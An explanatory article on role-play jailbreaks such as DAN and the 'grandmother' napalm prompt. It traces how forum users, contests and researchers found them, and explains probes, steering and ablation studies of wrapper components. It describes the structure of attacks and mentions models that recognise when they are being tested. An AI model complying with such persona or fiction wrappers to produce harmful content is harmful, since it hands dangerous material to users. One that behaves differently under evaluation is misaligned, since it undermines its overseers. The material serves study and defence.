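# Role-play jailbreaks and the "grandmother" prompt: how users found them and why model internals did not foretell them

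## How chatbots come to refuse, and what it means to look inside them

A role-play jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to produce content it would normally refuse, by giving it a character to play or a fictional scene to continue. The best-known example dates from April 2023, when chatbots would usually decline a direct request for instructions on making napalm. Kotaku's *People Are Using A ‘Grandma Exploit’ To Break AI* reported that Clyde, the bot on the chat service Discord, listed ingredients after a user asked it to act as a late grandmother who told bedtime stories about making napalm.

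The grandmother prompt openly mentions napalm. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) tested how role-play affects a model's response to similarly visible requests. They took harmful requests that the model refused when they stood alone and placed each one, unaltered, inside a role-play text (a "wrapper"). The model still refused some of the wrapped requests but not others.

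The people who found such prompts had only a chat window. Developers and researchers have tools for reading a model's internal states, but so far these have helped them explain role-play jailbreaks after the fact more than predict them. Part of the reason is how chatbots come to refuse requests.

### Pretraining, post-training and refusal

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in two phases. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the model until it predicts well what comes next in an enormous body of text, including news articles, code, forum arguments and novels. In *The persona selection model*, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, compares the result to a very sophisticated autocomplete engine.

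Predicting text well takes more than grammar, because what people say depends on what they want and know. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the longer paper behind Anthropic's account, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself. A plausible continuation has to reflect David's ambition and Linda's ignorance of it. A pretrained model can therefore continue text in many voices, including those of liars, chemists and grandmothers. Marks and colleagues call these simulated characters personas.

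Such a model can already serve as a crude assistant if the developer lays out the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and has the model continue the Assistant's side. The second phase, post-training, shapes how the model writes that side. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods: further training on curated conversations, reinforcement learning in which a separate model built from human feedback scores the replies, and training against a written specification of how the chatbot should behave. This training makes helpful and accurate replies more probable and harmful ones less so. The result is the Assistant persona, the helpful and harmless character that answers by default.

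The Assistant character learns to refuse through training. Developers reward replies in which it turns down a request for weapon instructions and discourage replies that comply, which shifts the model's weights until a polite refusal is the likely continuation. No code inside the model compares a request with a list of forbidden subjects. The model generates a refusal as it does any other reply, and the likelihood of a refusal depends on the whole prompt. Kotaku described a second exchange in which Clyde refused to write a cartoon episode about making napalm, saying it could not promote violent or illegal content, but gave in after the user changed a detail of the plot, whereas a rule based on the subject would have produced the same answer both times.

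Standing instructions and filters, which sit around the model, look more like rules. Developers often place standing instructions ahead of a conversation, but the model processes these as more text, so their force also depends on learned behaviour. Many companies also run filters, separate programs that can block a prompt or a reply whatever the model would have written. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of a survey of AI companies' safety practices, shows that these layers can be separated. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave some outside testers its model with the normal filters, with the filters switched off, and in a "helpful-only" version with neither filters nor harmlessness training. Customers see only the combined result, so they often cannot tell which layer stopped a reply.

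It is unclear how firmly post-training fixes the default character. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, cites evidence that current post-training mostly makes shallow edits to what the model already contained. *The persona selection model*, by Marks and colleagues, gives a compatible account in which post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants, some more probable than others, and the text of a conversation still influences which one appears. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. Post-training may also give models goals that belong to no persona, and Anthropic's summary of the paper adds that longer post-training could make future systems less persona-like. The account fits 2023-style role-play prompts well as a way of thinking about the model,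 but it does not identify the computation that produces a refusal.

### Who has access to what

Software testers distinguish kinds of access by how much of a system they can see, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to AI. With black-box access, a person can send inputs and study the outputs. With white-box access, they have the whole system and can examine its weights and internal states or retrain it. Grey-box access falls between the two and might let them see the probabilities behind each word of a reply. The paper also tabulates which techniques each kind of access permits. Handwritten attacks, such as the grandmother prompt, need only black-box access, whereas studying a model's mechanisms requires its weights and internal states.

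Customers of a commercial chatbot have black-box access to the model, while its developer has white-box access. Discord's chatbot Clyde ran on OpenAI's technology, according to the OECD's *Discord's AI Chatbot Clyde Tricked into Sharing Dangerous Instructions via 'Grandma Exploit'* (2023), an entry in a register of AI incidents. Two companies, Discord and OpenAI, therefore stood between Clyde's users and the model's weights.

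Outside evaluators, whom developers invite to test models before release, usually have access closer to a customer's than to the developer's. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they are often restricted to black-box access, sometimes with a view of the model's written reasoning, and tend to get days when they need weeks. Two of them, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the Future of Life Institute's record, the longest continuous access at OpenAI was between two and three weeks, and the deepest still only let testers send prompts and read replies, though with the safeguards removed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of AI companies, grades audits by the confidence they can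 support. Its lowest grade, which requires black-box access plus some extras such as the ability to turn filters off, was achievable at the time of writing. The grade that requires white-box access to all of a company's models might become feasible in early 2027, but only if companies and auditors invested heavily.

Developers' in-house work shows most clearly what evaluators miss without deeper access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes how Anthropic looked for signs that its model Claude Mythos Preview recognised when it was being tested. The model's written reasoning mentioned this 0.8% of the time, while its internal states indicated it 6.5% of the time. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have whatever access a company's own evaluators relied on. OpenAI took a step in this direction on 16 November 2026, when it signed agreements with four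 independent assessors, including Apollo Research, for a first round of evaluations embedded in the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but notes that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

Much of the published research on jailbreaks and model internals uses open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights for download and anyone can get white-box access to them. Lu and colleagues studied Google's Gemma 2, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3, and Chowdhury and colleagues did their closest analysis on a small Llama model. Findings about what happens inside a model during a role-play jailbreak seldom come from the commercial product in which users first made the jailbreak work, and how far they apply to that product has to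 be established separately.

### Activations, directions, probes and steering

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, and this list is called the token's activation at that layer. In a real model, the list has thousands of numbers, none of which has a reliable meaning on its own. Researchers have had more success interpreting directions, which are lines through the space of possible activations along which some property varies.

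Suppose a model's activations at each layer consist of only two numbers, and a researcher records them at one layer for requests the model refuses and for requests it answers. The activations average (4, 5) for refused requests and (1, 1) for answered ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 4), an arrow that points from "answered" towards "refused". Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), a direction of length one.

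To project a new activation onto this direction, the researcher multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results:

- A harmful request on its own, with activation (3, 6), scores 3 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 6.6.
- The same request inside a role-play wrapper, with activation (5, 1), scores 5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 3.8.

The projection measures how far an activation lies towards "refused" and discards everything else about it. Real studies use the same method with longer lists, and much of the skill is in choosing what to subtract. For each harmful request, Chowdhury and colleagues wrote a harmless one with the same topic, grammatical form and output format, so that the difference between the two averages would reflect harm and as little else as possible.

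A probe is a small classifier that detects a property from a model's activations. In the toy model, it could be a simple cut-off. The two averages project to 6.4 and 1.4, so a natural cut-off is halfway between them, at 3.9. The probe would then flag the plain request, at 6.6, and narrowly miss the wrapped one, at 3.8. Lowering the cut-off would catch both but also flag more harmless requests.

Sharkey and colleagues name two limits of probes that matter for jailbreaks. Training a probe requires labelled examples of a property, so a probe finds only what its makers thought to look for. A probe also detects only correlation. It may read a property accurately from activations that play no part in what the model writes, or it may pick up an accidental feature of the training examples, which is a real danger when it draws on thousands of numbers. They therefore recommend testing probes on data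 unlike their training data.

Steering tests whether a direction affects a model's replies by shifting the activations along it while the model is running. Adding twice the direction (0.6, 0.8) to the wrapped request's activation moves it from (5, 1) to (6.2, 2.6) and raises its projection from 3.8 to 5.8. If the model now refuses, the direction has some influence on refusal; if nothing changes, the probe was probably reading something that accompanies refusal without causing it. Anthropic has steered its own models Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to weaken the internal signs of being under test, and Apollo Research reports that certain kinds of misbehaviour then became somewhat more common. Lu and colleagues have steered open-weight models along a direction that tracks how closely a model keeps to its Assistant persona.

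### Three things that "predicting a jailbreak" can mean

Claims that a model's internals "predict" jailbreaks are common and hard to compare, because the word covers three different achievements.

*Explaining* a known attack means taking a prompt that already works and showing what it changes inside the model. A good explanation includes a steering experiment, or something like it, in which undoing the internal change should bring back the refusal. Researchers could begin this work on the grandmother prompt only once the screenshots were circulating.

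*Recognising* an attack means flagging it before the model answers. A probe running inside Clyde would have done this if it had flagged the first grandmother prompt without any earlier example of one. The fair test is a held-out attack, a type of jailbreak that the probe's makers kept out of its training data. But recognition still depends on someone else having written the prompt. A probe scores only the text it receives, so low scores on every prompt so far don't guarantee anything about the next one.

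*Foreseeing* an attack means describing it before anyone has written it. To foresee the grandmother prompt, someone with OpenAI's weights in March 2023 would have had to conclude from the model's internals that a bereaved grandchild asking for a bedtime story would get an answer that someone who asked directly would not. Sharkey and colleagues hope that understanding the mechanisms of jailbreaking will let developers anticipate how users might get around safeguards. They consider predicting a system's behaviour harder than monitoring it, and more desirable. The most ambitious form of foresight would be to catalogue a model's mechanisms so thoroughly that a developer could show that none of them leads to the unwanted behaviour.

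A theory that fits every known case can look as if it would have predicted them. A reader raised this objection in the comments on *The persona selection model* at LessWrong, a discussion forum. One of the theory's main pieces of evidence is the surprising finding that models trained to write insecure code became malicious in unrelated conversations. The theory's explanation is that insecure code is evidence of a malicious author. The reader argued that the theory could also have explained the opposite result, because most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know better. A co-author replied that the code looked egregious, not careless, and that the result had helped persuade him of the theory in the first place. The reader was not satisfied and wanted a forecast put on record before the outcome was known.

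The same demand applies to jailbreaks. Kotaku's reporter remarked in 2023 that asking a bot to pretend to be someone else seemed to be all it took, so anyone with a chat window could have forecast that some new role-play would work sooner or later. A forecast from the model's internals must also add something to that, such as which characters or scenes will succeed and on which models.

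## How users found role-play jailbreaks, from DAN to the grandmother prompt

The role-play jailbreak is slightly older than ChatGPT. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports on 38,961 attempts by paid crowdworkers to make Anthropic's experimental models say something bad. Anthropic's researchers also attacked the models informally and found that they could get a model to play a malevolent character by asking it to, a kind of attack missing from the crowdworkers' data. When asked to enter a mode named after 4chan, an anonymous message board, one model produced the sort of abuse that people post there. The paper describes these "roleplay attacks" in a few sentences among its limitations.

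OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, on 30 November 2022, so at least one laboratory knew the general idea before the public did. ChatGPT's users then found many specific characters and scenes that worked. They did much of this on public forums, which left a record of what they tried and when.

### The first week of ChatGPT

Willison (2022) posted *A new AI game* on his programming blog on 4 December, less than a week after ChatGPT's release. He invited readers to open a new chat, ask ChatGPT for ideas for crimes and, once it refused, try to talk it into giving a detailed list. He suggested using fiction, such as asking for help with the villains of a novel or discussing an "opposites world". Players had to start with the blunt request because the model's replies depend on the earlier conversation, and an early refusal made it much harder to trick. Willison still managed to get a list.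 He suspected that OpenAI could not fix the problem, because getting round the refusals took little more than imagination.

*Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features*, a LessWrong post from the same week, collects methods that other users were already sharing and reports how they performed when retested. On 4 December, users could get around ChatGPT's safety features by telling it to switch to an unsafe mode. Within days, ChatGPT answered the same request by saying it had only its default mode.

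### DAN and its revisions

The best-known character that winter was DAN, short for "do anything now", an AI that had supposedly broken free of OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023) credits the idea to Walker, a 22-year-old college student who posted on Reddit as u/walkerspider. Walker had seen people there get ChatGPT to imitate a computer terminal, or to discuss the Israeli-Palestinian conflict in the voice of a teenage "mean girl". He told the newspaper he wanted to find the limit of what ChatGPT would produce and show that its restrictions were not very strict.

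Walker told Getahun (2023, *Breaking ChatGPT*) that the forum was full of deliberately "evil" versions of ChatGPT and that he meant his to be neutral. His version would ignore the preset restrictions, which he thought were also blocking things they shouldn't. He developed the prompt in about an hour and a half of testing.

*ChatGPT DAN*, an entry in the internet culture encyclopedia Know Your Meme, instead credits u/Seabout with the first guide to creating a DAN, on 15 December 2022. But the phrase "the human version of DAN" in u/Seabout's title suggests that a DAN already existed. Slashdot, a technology news site, credits u/walkerspider and quotes an exchange in which DAN gives the date as 14 December. According to Slashdot, Walker had tricked the chatbot into giving a wrong date, so the exchange doesn't show that he came first. His own interviews and most of the press coverage give him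 the better claim, though none of these sources establishes the exact day.

Within days of Walker's post, DAN began refusing some questions, including ones about covid-19. Walker and others suspected that OpenAI was closing the loophole. The company declined to discuss DAN with The Washington Post, but its technology chief, Mira Murati, had said in December that it was updating ChatGPT's model weekly.

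Users reworded the prompt until it worked again and numbered the versions like software releases. According to Know Your Meme, u/AfSchool posted DAN 2.0 on 16 December. DAN 2.5 came from u/sinwarrior, who noticed that words such as "inappropriate" in the prompt made ChatGPT drop the character. DAN 3.0 followed on 9 January 2023.

By February, asking ChatGPT to pretend was no longer enough to jailbreak it. On 4 February, u/SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0, which made the role a game in which DAN started with 35 points, lost four for each refusal and would supposedly cease to exist at zero. Users could not carry out this threat, but people who tried the prompt reported that it brought ChatGPT back into character. Vice records two more versions on 7 February, DAN 6.0 and a prompt called SAM, for "Simple DAN".

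The people who wrote these versions had different motives. David Blunk, who made DAN 3.0, told Getahun that breaking the rules was fun and that OpenAI had made the model too restrictive, though he agreed it should have some filters. SessionGloomy wanted to beat the filters and see how popular the post would be compared with other DAN makers' posts. The maker of DAN 6.0 told Vice he objected to political biases he saw in ChatGPT and hoped exposing its failures would help programmers improve it.

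### The grandmother prompt and its variants

SiliconANGLE's *Discord brings AI to life in its social messaging app* (2023) reported that Discord turned Clyde into an AI chatbot on 9 March 2023. About six weeks later, a user asked Clyde to act as their late grandmother, who in the prompt had been a chemical engineer in a napalm factory. The user said they were asking because they missed her and were sleepy. Clyde answered as an affectionate old woman, described her work as important but hazardous, named ingredients and told the user to go to bed.

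Kotaku took the exchange from a screenshot shared by Annie, an administrator on Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers. *Google Is Making Drastic Moves*, a newsletter that draws on an interview by the news site TechCrunch, names Annie Versary as the prompt's author and says it took three messages. The newsletter also mentions a user who used a DAN prompt to get Clyde to discuss methamphetamine recipes, so the character that Reddit users had spent months repairing for ChatGPT could still work on a newer product.

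Gizmodo ran the same article as Kotaku, with social media posts that date the variants to 19 April 2023. Liam Galvin wrote that the idea did not work on ChatGPT until he added more abstraction, making the grandmother a character in a film script who recites malware source code to get her grandson to sleep. Another post that day replied to the "Grandma Exploit" with the napalm cartoon, an episode of *Rick and Morty*. The user GiornoPizza supplied the plot detail that got Clyde to comply, which was that the heroes would discourage anyone else from making napalm.

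DAN's makers told ChatGPT that OpenAI's policies did not apply to the character. The grandmother prompt did not mention policies, OpenAI or an unrestricted AI, so developers who had trained a model or filter to spot DAN's vocabulary would have gained little protection against it.

### How the search worked

All these users had only black-box access, but they could learn more from a reply than whether the prompt had worked. When Vice's reporters asked ChatGPT to play DAN and say the worst word it knew, it declined "even as DAN". ChatGPT had adopted the persona but still refused the request, so a user who got this reply would know which part of the prompt needed work.

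Early DAN prompts asked for two answers to every question, ChatGPT's usual one and DAN's, which made the two easier to compare. Walker's first test was a harmless request for the date and time. ChatGPT normally said it could not provide these, so an answer from DAN counted as progress.

Users then changed the prompt and tried again. Many of the recorded changes were small, such as removing a word from DAN or adding a plot detail to the cartoon. When a change helped, the user posted the new prompt, and others copied it, tried it on their own questions and posted further changes. Garbage Day's *Redditors Created A System For Threatening ChatGPT* describes the ChatGPT forum on Reddit as "one big crowdsourced project".

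Metz (2023) describes a more organised version of this exchange in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*. Early in 2023 Alex Albert, a computer science student, set up a website called Jailbreak Chat for prompts he had written or found on forums. Visitors could add prompts, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. One prompt gave ChatGPT the role of an evil confidant. It could get lockpicking instructions from the original model but seemed to work only occasionally on OpenAI's newer GPT-4.

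Votes mattered because a single test could mislead. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can work on one attempt and fail on the next. A user testing alone might mistake a lucky reply for an improvement, or an unlucky one for a patch. Reports from many users gave a better idea of whether a prompt worked.

For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people doing this work in December 2022 and January 2023, when it was new. They started with the most active participants in online discussions and asked each for further names. The group included research scientists, a penetration tester, an artist, a game designer and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm. From the interviews, they listed 12 strategies and 35 techniques. They describe the activity as manual, collaborative and driven mainly by curiosity and fun,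 with an "alchemist" mindset. They also call it non-malicious, but they recruited people who published their results openly, and people who wanted a working napalm recipe had good reason not to publish theirs.

Inie and colleagues cite a study of 92 people by Yu and colleagues, in which participants without special training in computing or language models jailbroke the models. Participants who rated their own jailbreaking knowledge more highly tended to succeed more often.

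### Why a crowd finds what a laboratory misses

A large group of users is more likely than a small team to find a working jailbreak because it can try more ideas. Suppose one new role-play idea in a thousand works. A team of ten people who try twenty ideas each has an 18% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). If ten thousand users try one idea each, the chance is more than 99.99% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). These figures assume that the ideas are independent. Ten colleagues with similar training will tend to have similar ideas, which lowers their chances further.

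Only one user has to find a prompt that works, because everyone else can copy it. This also makes users look more perceptive than they were, since the grandmother prompt became famous and the bedtime-story prompts that failed were mostly lost. Nobody knows how many of those there were.

The number of attempts does not fully explain the difference. Anthropic's crowdworkers made nearly 39,000 attempts, yet the company's own staff still found attacks that were not among them. The crowdworkers earned more by finishing tasks quickly, and some repeatedly filled in the same template with different words. About 15% of the crowdworkers made roughly 80% of the attempts. Reddit users, by contrast, got attention for prompts that were new, funny or effective. The crowdworkers also submitted no attacks on the models' ability to write code, and Anthropic's researchers thought that people with more specialist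 knowledge might have tried some.

### What the forums produced

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the fullest record of this search. It draws on three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites (including Jailbreak Chat) and two public datasets for a collection of 15,140 prompts covering December 2022 to December 2023. The platforms labeled 1,405 of these prompts as jailbreaks. To test the labels, three people independently classified a random sample of 400 prompts, and they agreed almost perfectly.

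Most contributors were amateurs, and 632 of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once. But 28 accounts kept working on them for more than 100 days. The busiest posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers in 250 days, moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those models appeared.

Shen and colleagues sorted the prompts into families by measuring how many characters would have to change to turn one prompt into another. They linked prompts that were similar enough and used a standard algorithm to find clusters of linked prompts. This produced 131 families, only 11 of which had nine or more members. The original DAN prompt and its close relatives formed the most widespread family. In others, users set up a second character who contradicted ChatGPT's normal answers, placed the request inside a fictional machine, or claimed to have switched on a developer mode. Because this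 method groups prompts by wording, grandmother prompts that two people wrote independently could have ended up in different families.

Families with fewer than nine prompts lasted 42 days on average and involved about two accounts, while larger ones lasted 208 days and involved 24 accounts. Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts stayed in circulation because more people copied and adapted them. Prompts typically started on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites 23 days later on average. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts in public, to avoid detection, and one family took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit.

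These lifespans are approximate. The earliest DAN prompt in the collection dates from 8 January 2023, more than three weeks after DAN appeared, because the prompts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum begin only in February.

Shen and colleagues then tested how well the jailbreaks worked. They combined five prompts from each of the 11 large families with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. They asked each question five times with each prompt, for a total of 107,250 samples. They counted an attempt as a success if the model answered the question instead of refusing or evading it.

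On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the average attack success rate was 68.5%, and the best prompt reached 99.8%. But the model also answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, because the policy covered subjects the model rarely refused, such as political lobbying and legal advice. Questions about illegal activity give a clearer comparison. GPT-3.5 answered 5.3% of these when asked directly, 51.7% with an average jailbreak and all of them with the best one. For GPT-4, the figures were 1.3%, 54.4% and 100%.

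Later versions of GPT-3.5 gave the following results across all the questions:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The old prompts therefore remained almost as effective in June as in March, despite complaints on Reddit that OpenAI was constantly patching them. Reddit users may have been right about particular prompts, and the version of GPT-3.5 offered to programmers may have differed from the one on ChatGPT's website. By November, OpenAI had clearly changed something, because its model refused even to add 1 and 1 when the request included one of the blocked jailbreaks. This suggests that the model, or a separate safeguard, had learned to recognise the text of the jailbreak itself.

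Small changes to the wrapper undid part of this protection. When Shen and colleagues introduced typing errors into 10% of the words, the best prompt's success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. Three prompts from the smaller families still succeeded more than 80% of the time without changes. OpenAI had blocked most of the widely circulated jailbreaks, but users could still get past the new safeguard by rewording a prompt and trying again, as they had done since DAN 2.0.

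### A competition with the same rules

In 2023, the HackAPrompt contest offered $37,500 in prizes for this kind of search. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes ten challenges, each giving a model a fixed task, such as translating a sentence into Spanish. Competitors had to make the model print a harmless phrase or reveal a hidden key instead. They could choose among three models, including ChatGPT, and saw the fixed instructions and the reply but nothing inside the model.

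More than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts. The organisers had followed the best practices of the time and believed their challenges were robust, but competitors solved nine of the ten within the first few days. Nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis.

The competition recorded failed attempts, which forums usually don't. Competitors could practise in an online playground before submitting. Of the 560,161 prompts they tried there, 7.7% worked. Of the 41,596 prompts they officially submitted, 83.2% worked. Anyone who saw only the submissions would greatly overestimate how often a first guess succeeds. Schulhoff and colleagues also found at least 6,000 prompts that worked only some of the time.

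Some solutions surprised the organisers. Several teams extracted a hidden key by typing little more than the word "key". Another team stopped ChatGPT from adding unwanted text after the target phrase by making the prompt so long that the model had room for only a few more words. Politeness did not seem to help, as "please" appeared less often in successful prompts.

HackAPrompt is better evidence about black-box search than about role-play. Competitors were overriding a developer's instructions and did not need to elicit content that the model would refuse as harmful. Inie and colleagues also wonder whether the fixed target phrase influenced the strategies people chose. Still, thousands of strangers beat defences that their designers trusted, using only a text box over a few days.

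### From the forums to the researchers

Security researchers also learned of the grandmother prompt through social media. Shimony and Dvash (2024) recall in *Operation Grandma* that they came across it on Mastodon while working on jailbreaks at CyberArk, a security company. They tried it on the Israeli Ministry of Labor's chatbot for employment questions. The chatbot replied with its service hours when they asked directly for code to encrypt a computer's files, but it wrote some poor-quality code after they said that their grandmother used to lull them to sleep with it.

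By June 2024, Shimony and Dvash had found the original prompt "a bit unstable" on leading models. They strengthened it with emotional persuasion methods from an academic paper and reported success on ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and several others, but not on Anthropic's Claude. Their post gives examples showing that the idea could still work a year later, but no success rates.

Academic researchers also relied on users' prompts. One early study classified 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, and Shen and colleagues note that programs for generating jailbreaks often start from prompts that people have shared online. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's president, reposted one of Albert's jailbreaks in 2023 and wrote that "democratized red teaming", in which the public looks for a model's flaws, was one reason the company released its models.

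### Whether the pattern continued

Hobbyists kept announcing new jailbreaks as the models improved. On 29 May 2024, a Twitter user called Pliny the Prompter released a version of GPT-4o with a jailbreak built in and declared it free of restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker* (2024) reports that OpenAI removed it within hours. The screenshots showed instructions for making drugs, but they could not prove that the model would answer every request. Another hobbyist, Amadon, told ChatGPT that they were playing a game in a fantasy world where its guidelines did not apply, and got it to explain how to make explosives, according to GZERO's *An explosive ChatGPT hack*. Amadon claimed that there was then "no limit" to what a user could ask for, but that one result is not enough to support the claim.

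Many of the later claims come from companies that sell AI security. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the firm NeuralTrust said it had broken the model's safeguards within 24 hours, partly through storytelling, as Slashdot reported. In 2026 another firm, Mindgard, said it had talked Claude into giving instructions for explosives. Such firms benefit from finding weaknesses, and a successful conversation does not show how many other attempts failed.

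CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, is a more disinterested source. It lists a jailbreak that affected seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The user first asks the chatbot how it should not reply to something, then alternates between ordinary and illicit questions. CERT/CC considers the flaw minor on its own but stresses that it is systemic. Like DAN and the grandmother prompt, the method needs only a conversation, but it doesn't assign the chatbot a character.

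The most consequential case of 2026 also involved no character. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers. The government believed that someone had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. According to Willison's *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, testers had given the model insecure code and asked it to review the code for security problems. It refused, but when they asked it to fix the code, it complied. With some further manual steps, they turned the results into scripts for testing the repairs.

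Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report, argued that this was not a jailbreak, because defenders need such a model to find and fix flaws. Anthropic called it a potential narrow jailbreak and said nobody had found a universal one, which would work across many kinds of request. Either way, the testers got past the refusal by rewording their request and reading the replies, much as Reddit users had done with DAN.

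## What a role-play prompt contains and why it can undo a refusal

Besides its request for napalm, the grandmother prompt contained a persona, a scene, an emotional appeal and an instruction about what to say. Each made a refusal less likely in a different way.

The persona replaced the Assistant with another speaker, a grandmother who had worked in a napalm factory. Her career made technical knowledge part of the character, and being a grandmother gave her a reason to share it with the user. The scene was a bedtime story, which rarely includes a refusal. The user's grief was the emotional appeal, and it made a refusal seem unkind. Finally, the user specified what the grandmother's stories had been about. Without that instruction, Clyde could have stayed in character and told a story about anything.

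These parts overlap. Napalm appears in the grandmother's career as well as in her stories, so the persona already carries some of the request.

### Five kinds of role-play

Other role-play jailbreaks combine similar parts in different proportions. *Foot In The Door* (Wang, Xie et al., 2024) collects jailbreaks from forums, blogs and research papers and sorts them by whether the user tries to change who the model is supposed to be, what kind of question it is answering, or how much pressure there is to answer.

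Users who ask for an unrestricted AI, as DAN's makers did, rely mostly on the persona. They describe a character with no rules and add instructions for staying in character. They include hardly any scene, although the points game in DAN 5.0 added pressure.

A sympathetic relative, such as the grandmother, has no declared exemption from any rules. Her relationship with the user makes the answer seem natural.

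The user can give the model a professional role in which the request would be routine. Wang and colleagues list police officers and detectives as examples and distinguish these "legal" roles from characters like DAN, who have no moral constraints.

A prompt that asks for a screenplay or novel can omit the persona. The chatbot may remain an assistant helping a writer, while the harmful content appears as dialogue or plot, as in the napalm cartoon.

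A story within a story adds another layer, as when Liam Galvin put the grandmother inside a film script.

Because a screenplay can work without a new persona, a change of persona cannot be the whole explanation for role-play jailbreaks.

### Testing the parts separately

Chowdhury and colleagues measured what several of these parts contribute. They wrote four wrappers, each with a professional role: an academic threat analyst, a military intelligence officer, a member of a security team simulating an attack, and a historian of security breaches. They gave four open-weight models 920 harmful requests from two public test collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, with and without the wrappers.

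Without a wrapper, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the requests, depending on the model and the collection. Wrapping the requests lowered the refusal rate to between 0% and 10.4%, averaged over the four wrappers. Qwen3's rate fell the most, from 99.4% of the AdvBench requests to none. Some wrappers worked better than others. Llama refused 21% of the HarmBench requests in the historian's wrapper, but only 1% in the military one.

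This comparison is flawed because, for three of the models, the plain requests, but not the wrapped ones, came with a standing instruction to be a helpful assistant. The drop in those models' refusals therefore reflects two changes at once. Gemma does not accept such instructions, so it had none in either condition, and its refusals on AdvBench still fell from 52.7% to 4.2%.

The starting figure for Gemma's refusals may be too low, because a program counted them by searching for typical phrases. In a later test that used about half of the AdvBench requests and a language model as the judge, Gemma refused 98.8% of the plain requests.

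That later test also removed the flaw by treating standing instructions the same way throughout. Chowdhury and colleagues divided each wrapper into a persona, a scenario around the request, and closing instructions about the task, rules and form of the answer. They then tried all eight combinations. The judge sorted the replies into refusals, harmful compliance and everything else, such as safe discussion or empty answers. These are the averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5:

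| Parts placed around the request | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

No part of the wrapper had much effect alone. The persona added about 4 percentage points of harmful compliance, the scenario 5, and the closing instructions 12 or 13. The full wrapper produced harmful compliance 80% of the time, compared with the about 35% expected if these effects simply added up.

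The pattern was similar with Qwen3 included. Without a persona, combining the scenario and the closing instructions raised harmful compliance 38.4 points above the closing instructions alone and 53.7 points above the scenario alone. Adding the persona to both raised it by another 12.4 points.

The persona can add more than the last figure, and in the three-model results it added 31.2 points when only the scenario was present. A part's contribution depends on what else is in the prompt, which may be why small edits mattered so much to the users who found these jailbreaks. The plot detail that made the napalm cartoon work, for example, might have had no effect in another prompt.

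The models refused about equally often when the prompt combined the persona and scenario as when it combined the scenario and closing instructions, but harmful compliance was 15 points higher with the closing instructions. These instructions may therefore help determine whether a model that has stopped refusing gives a substantial answer.

The labels are the weakest part of this experiment. The judge marked 9,302 of 58,496 replies as uncertain, and no human independently checked the final labels. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated what would happen if every uncertain or "other" label were wrong in the least favourable direction. The 38.4-point effect would shrink to 9.9 points and the 53.7-point effect to 17.9. The persona's effect could become negative, and the scenario and closing instructions might no longer reinforce each other. The errors are unlikely to all fall in that direction,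 but the two large effects are clearly better supported than the persona's effect or the reinforcement.

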